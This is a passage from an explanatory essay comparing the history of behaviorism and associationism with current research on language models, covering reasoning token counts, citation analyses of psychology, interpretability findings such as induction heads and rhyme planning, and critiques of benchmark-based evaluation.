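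When models write out their reasoning, researchers can count the tokens they produce before answering. In one test, o1 formed words from the first letters of other words with 100% accuracy and from their second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Like Sternberg's participants, it showed a difference in difficulty even though it made almost no mistakes. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also needed more tokens for computer programs written in an unfamiliar form, and was still less accurate on them.

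Token counts also sometimes correlate with human response times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues of seven kinds of reasoning task. Within a task, the model DeepSeek-R1 tended to reason at greater length on the problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.57. The correlation between the task averages was 0.97, but this was calculated from only seven data points.

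Part of such a match may come from question length, since people take longer to read long questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) adjusted for length and still found a clear correlation for at least one model. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when people and models judged made-up words.

Hu and Wang found a more specific similarity in arithmetic. People took reliably longer over sums that required carrying, but only when the sums were written in digits rather than words. The larger of two open models showed the same pattern in its token counts, which is hard to explain if it simply writes more whenever a question looks difficult. But *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cautions that such correlations do not show that people and models use the same algorithm.

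Using more tokens does not necessarily help a model either. When Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, reasoning typically used over 200 times as many tokens, but the median change in the counting limit was zero. Token counts also leave out anything a model works out without writing it down, which newer models do more often.

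## Was behaviorism refuted, or did psychologists move on?

Textbooks often divide the history of psychology into three stages. Psychologists first studied the mind through introspection. Behaviorists then studied behavior instead because introspection was unreliable, and finally cognitive psychologists overthrew behaviorism and brought back the mind. If behaviorism failed a decisive test, researchers who study AI models in the same way have reason to worry. Its decline is a much weaker warning if psychologists mostly became interested in other questions.

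### Was there a revolution?

Much of the talk of revolution comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of assumptions and exemplary experiments that settles basic questions. The paradigm can't explain some results, called anomalies. If important anomalies persist, the field enters a crisis, and scientists may adopt a new paradigm that explains them.

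Leahey (1992), in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, argues that psychology never changed in this way. Behaviorists shared no paradigm that could be overthrown, because they disagreed about basic questions such as whether a theory could mention anything between stimulus and response. The supposed anomalies are also hard to find. One candidate was the discovery that children and animals learn to tell things apart differently, but by the early 1960s behaviorists were explaining such results by chains of unobserved stimuli and responses, much as Hull had explained a rat's apparent foresight.

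Even the first change, from studying consciousness to studying behavior, was less sudden than textbooks suggest. Leahey notes that nobody at the American Psychological Association's 1910 meeting, three years before Watson's manifesto, defended the definition of psychology as the study of consciousness.

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* (1986), Baars says he believes a "quiet" revolution took place between 1955 and 1965, but most of the psychologists he interviewed did not describe it as a revolution. Leahey thinks the idea of a revolution caught on only after Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared. James Jenkins, who ran a research center at the University of Minnesota, recalled that everybody there "toted around their little copy" of Kuhn's book.

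In *'Introspectionism' and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, Costall (2006) calls all three stages "largely mythical". Psychologists ran objective experiments before Watson and used introspection after him. Cognitive psychologists also kept the behaviorists' basic experiment, in which the researcher presents a stimulus, records a response and tries to explain what happened in between. In 1960 George Miller and two colleagues jokingly called themselves "subjective behaviorists". Costall regards this continuity as a failure, because it left psychologists with the behaviorists' sharp division between observable behavior and a hidden mind.

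The textbook story is also mostly American. When Miller attacked behaviorism in a lecture at Oxford in 1963, he puzzled the audience. He later learned that England had only three behaviorists, none of whom had been in the room. *Origins of the cognitive (r)evolution* (Mandler, 2002) describes the American change as a slow, piecemeal return to ideas that predated behaviorism and had survived in Europe.

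Greenwood (1999), in *Understanding the "cognitive revolution" in psychology*, rejects Kuhn's model but also denies that cognitive psychology grew smoothly out of a more liberal behaviorism. In Greenwood's account, psychologists replaced intervening variables, which only summarize observations, with hypothetical constructs. Sternberg's one-at-a-time search through remembered digits is one such construct. This account explains how psychologists could change their theories a great deal while keeping the same kind of data.

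### Counting citations

Historians usually judge behaviorism's influence from a few famous books and papers. Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, instead analyzed 119,278 articles published between 1920 and 1970. For each decade, they grouped the 200 or so most-cited authors by how often they were cited together. The groups that contained the well-known behaviorists received 19% of these authors' citations in the 1920s and between 27% and 30% in each later decade. In every decade, a group dominated by psychologists who measured intelligence and personality received more. In the 1960s, Freud received 6,290 citations, almost four times as many as the leading behaviorist, Kenneth Spence.

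These figures do not show that behaviorism was unimportant. Behaviorists could have led experimental research on learning while making up a minority of a field that also included therapists and designers of intelligence tests. Citations also don't measure control over jobs and money. In *Looking back* (Hobbs and Burman, 2009), a published debate, Burman quotes Miller recalling that behaviorists had owned the honors, the textbooks and the money in American psychology. But the percentages may also be too high, because the behaviorist groups included some of behaviorism's critics.

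*A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, 2023) used the same method on 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990. The table shows how the citations of the 800 most-cited authors were divided in some of the periods it covers.

| Period | Behaviorist group | Cognitive group |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | 14% | None yet |
| 1956–1960 | 26% | None yet |
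| 1961–1965 | 22% | 18% |
| 1971–1975 | 21% | 26% |
| 1986–1990 | 5% | 28% |

Behaviorism was therefore growing in the 1950s, when textbooks say its fall began. Cognitive psychology grew alongside it for more than a decade, mostly at the expense of psychoanalysis and mental testing. Behaviorism declined steeply only after the mid-1970s, so if one experiment or argument had refuted it by 1960, most psychologists took many years to recognize that.

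*Changes in Modern Psychology* (Friman and colleagues, 1993) counted citations to leading journals between 1979 and 1988. Citations to cognitive psychology rose, while citations to behavioral psychology remained high with no downward trend. According to Engelen and colleagues, the study used four specialist journals for each school, and three of the four behavioral ones dealt mainly with therapy or other applications. Such journals can remain highly cited while behaviorists disappear from the list of psychology's most-cited authors, so this result is compatible with the last row. Together, the two results suggest that behaviorism became a separate specialty. Engelen and colleagues also found that from the 1970s behaviorists cited general psychology journals less and less.

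The date when cognitive psychology overtook behaviorism depends on the measure. American Scientist's *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* puts it at about 1971 based on the subjects psychologists wrote about, and at about 1979 based on citations.

### Why did behaviorism decline?

Some behaviorist predictions did fail. Latent learning was a problem for the law of effect, and later experiments challenged the assumption that an animal can learn to connect any signal with any consequence. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavored water while a light flashed and a device clicked. Rats that were then made ill avoided the flavor, while rats that were shocked avoided the light and noise. But a behaviorist can accept that evolution has made some connections easier to learn than others. The result also came too late to have started the cognitive movement, which already had leading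 authors by 1965.

Mandler points to a different weakness, that behaviorists could not deal with central questions about human psychology. Watson had insisted there was no sharp line between human and animal behavior, but a theory based on experiments with rats offered few predictions about how people understand a story or plan a journey. This is a good reason to look for another theory, though it doesn't prove the old one was wrong about rats.

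Behaviorists were also running out of rewarding problems. In his column *What Happened to Behaviorism*, the memory researcher Roediger (2004) suggests that by the 1970s they were doing increasingly complicated experiments on smaller and smaller questions, while the theory of Hull and Spence needed more and more adjustable parameters. The long argument over whether rats learn places or turns fits this description.

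Leahey argues that the main pressure for change came from outside psychology, especially from computer science. Behaviorists who wanted to describe steps between stimulus and response had only a clumsy notation of smaller stimuli and responses. With a program, psychologists could describe the same steps exactly, and a machine that proved theorems showed that inner processes did not require a nonphysical mind. The computer is probably the most important of the proposed causes, because it explains why psychologists, who had always been free to speculate about the mind, could now test their speculations with experiments.

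Young researchers helped the cognitive movement grow but do not explain how it began. Engelen and colleagues compared the ages of the most-cited authors and found that in the early 1960s the leading cognitive psychologists were no younger than the leading behaviorists. Both groups were younger than the leaders of the rest of psychology. Cognitive psychology became the more attractive choice for young researchers only after it was established. Funding may also have helped only later, though neither citation study measured its effect. If Miller was right about who had the money, funding can't have started the change, but it could have sped it up once cognitive psychologists controlled jobs and grants.

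Roediger thinks Chomsky's review was only a minor cause, because most psychologists were more impressed by new experiments than by a linguist's arguments. The citation record suggests a somewhat larger role for Chomsky, who was one of the three authors whose citations rose fastest in the late 1960s. All three worked on the psychology of language. But Chomsky's count includes citations of his theory of grammar, so it doesn't measure how much the review itself mattered.

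### What survived

Behaviorists never stopped working. Roediger reports that their main American association had more than 4,200 members in 2003. Therapists use methods from behaviorist laboratories to treat phobias, and psychiatric wards have used tokens, which patients can exchange for rewards, to change behavior. Roediger also considers whether behaviorism won, since almost all experimental psychologists now collect data that other people can check. Mandler had told Baars much the same thing: "In that sense, everybody is a behaviorist today."

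Theories of reinforcement survived too, though in a form Watson might not have recognized. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The rats learned very little about the light even though it was repeatedly paired with the shock, so pairing alone was evidently not enough to produce learning.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains this. Each signal has an associative strength, which is how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes as follows:

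change in strength = learning rate × (actual outcome − total strength of all signals present)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a tone comes before food on three trials. The food counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the tone starts with a strength of 0.

| Trial | Strength before | Prediction error | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
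| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The food is the same each time, but the animal learns less from it because it is less surprising. Suppose we now add a light to the tone. The tone already predicts 0.875 of the food, so the error is only 0.125 and the light gains 0.0625. The light would have gained 0.5 if it had been presented without the tone before the food.

Nobody can see an associative strength or a prediction error in an animal's behavior. A strict behaviorist could still treat them as intervening variables, because we can calculate both from the history of trials. But in the 1990s neuroscientists found dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains whose firing resembled a prediction error. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they responded to the signal instead, and their firing dropped if the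 juice did not arrive. This made the prediction error a hypothetical construct, which researchers could look for in the brain with an electrode.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats each trial as a single event, so it can't learn from what happens within a trial. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which updates predictions from moment to moment. In a simple version,

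prediction error = reward now + prediction at the next moment − prediction at this moment

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 80% one move later. It can use the 30-point difference to raise its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end.

Developers use related methods to train language models. In one common method, a second network estimates the score an answer will receive, and training makes the answer more probable if it scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. Another method replaces this estimate with the average score of several answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first answer has an error of 0.75 and each of the others has an error of −0.25. In both methods, as with Kamin's rats, the effect of a reward depends on what was expected.

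### Which lessons need a refutation?

Behaviorism was never cleanly refuted, and cognitive psychologists made their own discoveries almost entirely with behavioral data. The fall of behaviorism therefore doesn't show that behavioral evaluations of AI models will fail. Nor does it show that rewards explain nothing, since theories of reinforcement became part of how developers train models. Behaviorism and cognitive psychology also grew side by side for a long time, so we can't assume that a better approach will quickly replace an older one.

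The case against banning theories about inner processes rests on what psychologists achieved after they ignored the ban. Sternberg's theory made predictions that a summary of the response times would not have made. Even if his theory is wrong, it gave other psychologists something definite to test.

Other lessons are that two programs can give the same answers by different methods, that a cause chosen after the fact can explain any remark, and that an animal or a model may know more than its performance shows. These would hold even if most psychologists had remained behaviorists. Likewise, if most model researchers turned to interpretability, that alone would not show that their behavioral results were wrong.

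## Do language models revive associationism?

Behaviorists took much of their theory of learning from associationism, the older view that thought and learning consist of links between ideas, stimuli or responses, strengthened by experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* describes how British philosophers used these links to explain why one thought follows another. David Hume thought ideas become linked when the experiences behind them resemble each other, occur close together, or are cause and effect. If you have always seen salt next to pepper, thinking of one will bring the other to mind. Later theorists studied links between things an experimenter could observe. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that had often come before food, and Hull treated habits as links between stimuli and responses.

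Associationism lost most of its influence on theories of thought and language after the cognitive revolution. Language models seem to bring it back, because training consists of billions of small changes to connection strengths, each of which reduces an error. But an associationist can make at least three claims, and models might support some of them without supporting the others:

- Learning works by gradually adjusting the strength of links.
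- What a learner ends up with is only a set of links.
- A learner needs no built-in structure beyond the ability to form links.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* illustrates the difference between the first two. Suppose a father makes dinner every time he comes home. His child might form a bare link, so that thoughts of the father bring on thoughts of dinner. But the child might also learn a rule that if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon. The same experience could produce either, but they differ in what can change them. Offering you $50,000 won't stop you from associating salt with pepper, but a child who learned the rule will stop expecting dinner as soon as the father says he isn't cooking tonight.

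### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the research program that modeled thought with artificial neural networks. They started by observing that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity.

Systematicity is easy to explain if thinking uses symbols that combine by rules, as in a formal language, a theory described in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2025). A thinker who has the pattern "X loves Y" and symbols for John and Mary can put either symbol in either place, and so can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. Associative links don't explain this ability, because the same three ideas are linked in both thoughts. A person can also associate "toucan" with "green"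 without thinking that any toucan is green.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists faced a dilemma. If a network has no structured symbols, its systematicity is an accident, since someone could also build a network that can represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John." If it does have structured symbols, then the theory of symbols explains the thinking, and the network merely implements the symbols.

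Some philosophers replied that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Paul Smolensky instead showed how a network could represent who loves whom. In his scheme, the network multiplies the numbers that stand for each person by the numbers for that person's role, then adds the results. For a simplified version, let John be 2, Mary 3, the lover's role 10 and the beloved's role 1:

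John loves Mary = (2 × 10) + (3 × 1) = 23

Mary loves John = (3 × 10) + (2 × 1) = 32

The same ingredients give different totals, just as the digits 2 and 3 can make 23 or 32. Smolensky used lists of numbers, which can distinguish many more people and roles. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this shows only that a network can be systematic, when the task was to explain why thinkers have to be.

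In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether a network could learn to be systematic. They taught people made-up words for rows of colored circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "lug" means a blue circle, then "lug fep" should mean three blue circles. They trained a small transformer on a long series of such puzzles and changed the meanings of the words each time, so it could not succeed by memorizing them. The transformer gave the systematic answer on new puzzles about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people. But it failed other tests that required longer answers or more complex sentences than it had practiced.

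Lake and Baroni's result is a good answer to anyone who thought that networks could not generalize systematically. It also suggests a different answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, that a learner becomes systematic because its experience rewards it. Language gives people plenty of practice at this. But Lake and Baroni designed their training specifically to teach this skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar limit in a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. Their networks learned to use a new word from very few examples, after training on no more speech than a child hears, but they had to practice learning words first.

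### One comparison, opposite conclusions

Large language models do much more than these small networks, but some writers still think associationism describes them. Roitblat argues in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models* that they are stimulus-response machines. The text so far is the stimulus, the next token is the response, and the layers in between are like the unobserved stimuli and responses that some behaviorists proposed. He concludes that the models are not intelligent. He argues that a model stores only how probable each token is in each context, so it can't represent whether a statement is true, hypothetical or forbidden, and that it has to learn every link between a context and a token independently.

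Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, adds that the burden of proof has shifted since the 1950s. Psychologists did not know what mechanism produced human behavior, but we know how engineers built the models, so it would take "extraordinary evidence" to show that they have cognitive processes. He gives an example of a mistake that seems to come from learned associations. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. Web searches found thousands of pages with the question about a pound of each, and almost none with the version that compares a kilogram to a pound.

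Some behaviorists today accept the same comparison and think it vindicates Skinner. In their view, training implements the law of effect, a prompt is a combination of stimuli, and activity in the hidden layers is private behavior, which Skinner also expected reinforcement to shape. Models produce new text by recombining many small associations, and with enough of these they can also respond to abstract rules. These behaviorists see little point in tracing the mechanism, since a different network could have learned the same behavior from the same training.

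Learning to predict text resembles the law of effect less than it seems to. Thorndike's cats had to press the lever before a reward could strengthen the pressing. When a model learns to predict text, training makes the correct token more probable even if the model would never have produced it, and computes a separate change for each weight. Later training on scored answers is much closer to the law of effect.

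Cameron Buckner takes a more moderate position in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), arguing that neural networks support a form of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. In Buckner's version, a learner may start with general faculties such as attention and memory, but not with knowledge of particular subjects. Rothschild notes in *The New Associationism* (2026) that Buckner emphasizes how the same network designs work in many areas of psychology.

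Roitblat's argument depends on what training produces. If a model has to learn each link independently, researchers who look inside the model should find links tied to particular words and contexts. Finding procedures that work on almost any content would fit Buckner's view better. The behaviorists' view is compatible with either finding, so it is harder to refute but also less informative.

### Repeating a sequence it has never seen

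The best-understood procedure of this kind is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a model reads the random words "lamp river seven moss" and, some way further on, "lamp river". Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "seven":

1. The earlier head copies information about each word into the position after it. The position of "seven" now also contains the information that "river" came before.
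2. At the second "river", the later head searches for a position that "river" came before, and finds "seven".
3. The later head copies "seven" and makes it more probable as the next word.

If the text had been "river purple", the same two heads would have predicted "purple". Olsson and colleagues stress that the heads follow a simple algorithm, not a stored table of which words tend to follow which. The weights don't change, so the model holds the new pairing only in its activations.

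Roitblat's claim that a model must learn every link independently is therefore false, at least for repeated text. But the result may still fit Hume's view of association, because the heads predict that what followed "river" once will follow it again, just as an association between neighboring words would. The model has learned a general way of forming associations, which it can apply to words it has never seen together.

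It is less clear how much models rely on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form early in training, just as models suddenly get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads greatly reduced this ability in small models, but most of the evidence for large models was correlational. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights made their predictions of artificial sequences no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance.

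### Roles instead of words

An induction head needs an earlier appearance of the same word, so it can't explain how a model follows a pattern with new words. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could recognize a pattern in new syllables. After hearing ABA sequences such as "ga ti ga", the infants distinguished ABA from ABB sequences made of new syllables. Marcus argued that links between particular sounds could not explain this, since the test sounds were new, and that the infants must have something like algebraic variables.

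Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of problem to Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two complete examples made of random words and a third that the model had to finish. It was right 95% of the time. The researchers propose that it works in three stages:

1. In the early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and record the role of the last one, such as "same as the first".
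2. In the middle layers, other heads look at the roles in the completed examples and predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished example and makes it more probable.

The researchers tested this by copying activations between prompts. The table shows a shortened version with one complete example in each.

| Pattern | Complete example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
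|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup dog cup | sun hat … | sun |
| ABB | dog cup cup | hat sun … | sun |

The correct answer to both the ABA and ABB prompts is "sun". If the middle heads carry the word "sun", copying their output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If they carry the role "same as the second", the model should favor "hat", the second word of the ABA prompt's unfinished example. For a fairly small number of heads, the prediction did move toward "hat". When the researchers removed the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In the comparison runs, they had to remove almost every head to cause the same drop.

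The middle heads overlap strongly with function-vector heads, which identify the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Most of the middle heads are not ordinary induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes that function-vector heads drive learning from examples in the prompt. If that is right, copying by ordinary induction heads explains less of what models do than Olsson and colleagues suspected.

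Fodor and Pylyshyn could cite these results as support, since the network seems to solve the problem with something like symbols. Yang and colleagues partly agree, but note that nobody built the symbols in. The network also does not "merely" implement symbols, because the heads' output still contained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. A theory that mentioned only the symbols would not predict this difference, so the details of the network matter to the explanation.

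### Choosing the rhyme first

If each word were just a response to the words before it, a model writing verse could wait until the end of the line to choose a rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected this of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

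Lindsey and colleagues used a second, easier-to-read network to find patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing both patterns and adding one for "green" changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. In another test on 25 poems, which Jacopin (2026) describes in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adding the pattern for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

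Lashley used slips such as "our queer old dean" to argue that speakers plan ahead. The early activation of "rabbit" is more direct evidence of planning. It counts against a simple chain of words but not against every associationist theory, because the activation could guide the words that lead up to "rabbit", much as early chewing movements guide a rat toward food in Hull's theory.

Evidence of planning in models with downloadable weights is mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. They tested five Qwen models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to say "accountant" should first say "an". Only the largest model, with 14 billion weights, did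 this reliably. When they removed the internal patterns for the planned word, the models became less likely to choose "an". But when the same models wrote couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line in three families of models, and more easily in larger models. They found that only one model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, depended on this information. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planned rhymes in 23 models, some with as few as a billion weights.

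Jacopin looked for the plan in four small models, the largest with 2.6 billion weights, and did not find it at the line break. Adding a word there made the model start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 attempts, but did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin does not think this refutes the finding about Claude, which is a much larger model. But the results show that a model can rhyme without this kind of plan, so a well-rhymed couplet is poor evidence of planning.

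### How small adjustments produce a general procedure

Training does not require the weights to store a separate link for each pair of words. Learning that "seven" follows "river" doesn't help a model predict what follows "lamp", whereas a procedure for looking up what followed a word the last time it appeared helps with every pair. Every repeated name or phrase in the training text moves the weights slightly toward this procedure, and these changes accumulate, while changes toward storing a particular pair accumulate only when that pair recurs.

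In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a simple copying task. They proved that training could move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however many weights there were. In their experiments, three of these directions accounted for why an induction head appeared.

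The learning rule is not enough by itself, though. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads form in networks with two attention layers but not in networks with one, because the later head needs information the earlier head has moved. Yang and colleagues point to two other features that every transformer has from the start: it can measure how similar two positions in a text are, and it can find a position using different information from what it retrieves there. A network without these features might never have learned to handle roles, however long the training.

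This counts against the claim that learners need no built-in structure, but it fits Buckner's view well, because comparing and retrieving are useful for almost any subject. Other successful designs have more built in. For example, image-recognition networks are often built to process every small patch of a picture in the same way, which suits images but not every kind of data. Rothschild also warns that a general learning rule can operate alongside biases specific to one domain. Children may still be born with expectations about number, other people's actions or grammar.

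Rothschild defends a "modest but genuine" associationism, limited to how learning works, and holds that what such training produces "is not itself associationist". The induction heads and the ABA experiment support this. They also meet much of Roitblat's demand for extraordinary evidence, because researchers found the mechanisms, predicted the effects of changing them, and were largely right. Roitblat could still object that copying a word or following an ABA pattern falls far short of intelligence. The behaviorists could call the heads private behavior reinforced by training, but no one could have predicted from that description that a one-layer network can't form them.

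### How much of a model is still association?

Some of what models learn does behave like a set of links. People who always hear "salt and pepper" think of pepper on hearing "salt" more readily than the other way round. Lampinen and colleagues found a stronger asymmetry in networks they tested on reversed facts, such as who taught Aristotle. The networks needed the original sentence in the prompt to answer correctly. Evidently, the same network can store a fact so that it works in only one direction, and also have a general procedure for using the fact in either direction when it is in the prompt.

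Nobody has measured how much of a large model's ordinary conversation depends on each of these mechanisms. Repeated words, ABA patterns and couplets are convenient to study because the right answer is short and predictable. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These mechanisms also don't show how people think. Marcus had only the infants' behavior as evidence, so he could not tell whether an infant who recognizes an ABA pattern uses roles as Llama does or something that no transformer has.

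## Is model psychology repeating behaviorism?

Several critics think researchers who study AI models have become behaviorists without noticing. Li, Wang and Wu (2026) criticize the psychology of language models in *The ghost of behaviorism*. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, write that most research on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) assumes that only behavior needs studying. They think interpretability could now bring about a change like psychology's cognitive revolution. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, makes the most detailed case and traces the problem to Alan Turing.

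### Turing's standard of evidence

In 1950 Turing, one of the founders of computer science, opened a paper with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaced it with the question of whether a machine could do well in an "imitation game". In the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed that if the interrogator can't tell, we should treat the machine as thinking.

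The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said a year earlier that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that the only way to be sure a machine felt anything would be to be the machine, and that we can't check other people's feelings either. Konigsberg replies that we know much more about other people than what they say. Someone who tells us they are in pain has a nervous system like ours and learned the word "pain" through injuries like ours, whereas with a machine we have only its words. This reply is good for pain but weaker for arithmetic, because we can always test a machine's arithmetic by giving it another problem.

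Konigsberg argues that AI researchers inherited Turing's standard through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. MMLU, for example, covers 57 academic subjects. The claim "GPT-4 achieves 86% on MMLU" describes performance. Konigsberg thinks separate evidence is needed for the claim "GPT-4 understands language", which attributes a construct to the model. Researchers often move from the first claim to the second because they describe the benchmark as a test of understanding.

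The distinction is sound, but Konigsberg's own history suggests that Turing is not mainly to blame. Early AI researchers also judged programs by their outputs, but they didn't draw such large conclusions. In the 1970s the program MYCIN recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists at Stanford, and its designers did not say that it understood medicine. IBM's researchers described Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, purely as engineering. Language models can attempt almost any task that people can put into words, which tempted researchers to make broader claims on the same kind of evidence. Turing's test also differs from a benchmark in that the interrogator can choose each question in light of the last answer.

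### What outputs can rule out

Konigsberg's central argument is that outputs underdetermine the mechanisms that produce them. Any output could have come from a mechanism that involves reasoning or from one that involves memorized answers or superficial cues. Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks can't show which mechanism was at work, because every test that records only inputs and outputs has the same problem.

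This is correct for a single answer, but a test can include many. If M(*a*) is the set of mechanisms that could produce answer *a*, a model that gives several answers must have a mechanism that belongs to all of the sets:

remaining mechanisms = M(answer 1) ∩ M(answer 2) ∩ M(answer 3) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means we keep only what the sets have in common, so each well-chosen question can remove some candidates. Suppose the problem is to find the cost of 6 apples at $2 each. A model could reproduce the answer from its training data, multiply all the numbers in the problem, or work out which numbers matter. All three methods give $12. If the tester changes the problem to 7 apples at $3, a model that only reproduces the old answer will get it wrong. If the tester instead adds a mention of 15 books on a shelf to the original problem, a model that multiplies everything will answer $180. A model that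 passes both tests is neither reproducing the old answer nor multiplying all the numbers.

Countless other mechanisms would also pass, including a large enough table of answers, so Konigsberg is right that outputs can never single out one mechanism. But outputs can still distinguish between two particular mechanisms, which is often all a researcher needs.

One of Konigsberg's examples from psychology shows this. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a picture of two of them. The children called them "wugs". They had never heard this plural, so they could not have memorized it. Berko could therefore conclude from what the children said alone that they must have had some general way of forming plurals.

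Konigsberg recommends similar tests for models. Some problems would have a familiar structure and new content, and others a new structure and familiar content. A model that combines learned principles should do better on the problems with new content, and one that relies on memory should do better on those with new structure. Konigsberg describes researchers who use such tests as having moved beyond the "behavioral framework", yet they still record only inputs and outputs. The argument therefore counts against inferring a mechanism from a single score, not against behavioral evidence in general. Watson could have approved of Berko's experiment too, and would have objected only to her talk of rules in the child's mind.

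### An irrelevant sentence

Konigsberg's main example is a model that scores 95% on school mathematics problems and then loses more than 20 percentage points when researchers add one irrelevant sentence to each problem. Konigsberg thinks this is evidence of memorization. A person who understands arithmetic would ignore the sentence, but it makes the problem look different from anything in the model's training data.

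The drop alone doesn't establish this. An irrelevant sentence makes a problem longer, adds another number and may suggest that another calculation is needed. Any of these could cause the mistakes. Schoolchildren who can do arithmetic are also sometimes tempted to use every number they are given.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these explanations by adding several kinds of clause to the same problems. If a problem asks how many eggs a farmer sells, a tempting but irrelevant clause might say that five of the eggs are unusually small. A neutral clause of the same length might say that the farm is five miles from town, or that it is some way from town. They also tested relevant clauses that required one more step. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three models lost with each kind of clause when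 they could reason step by step.

| Added clause | Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without a number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, with a number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Relevant, requires another step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Irrelevant but tempting, with a number | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

A neutral clause without a number also makes the problem look different, but it hardly affected the models, so unfamiliar wording is a poor explanation for the large drop. The extra number explains part of the drop, and most of the rest seems to come from the suggestion that the number matters. These results all come from the models' outputs. They don't prove that the models reason as people do, but they count against Konigsberg's interpretation.

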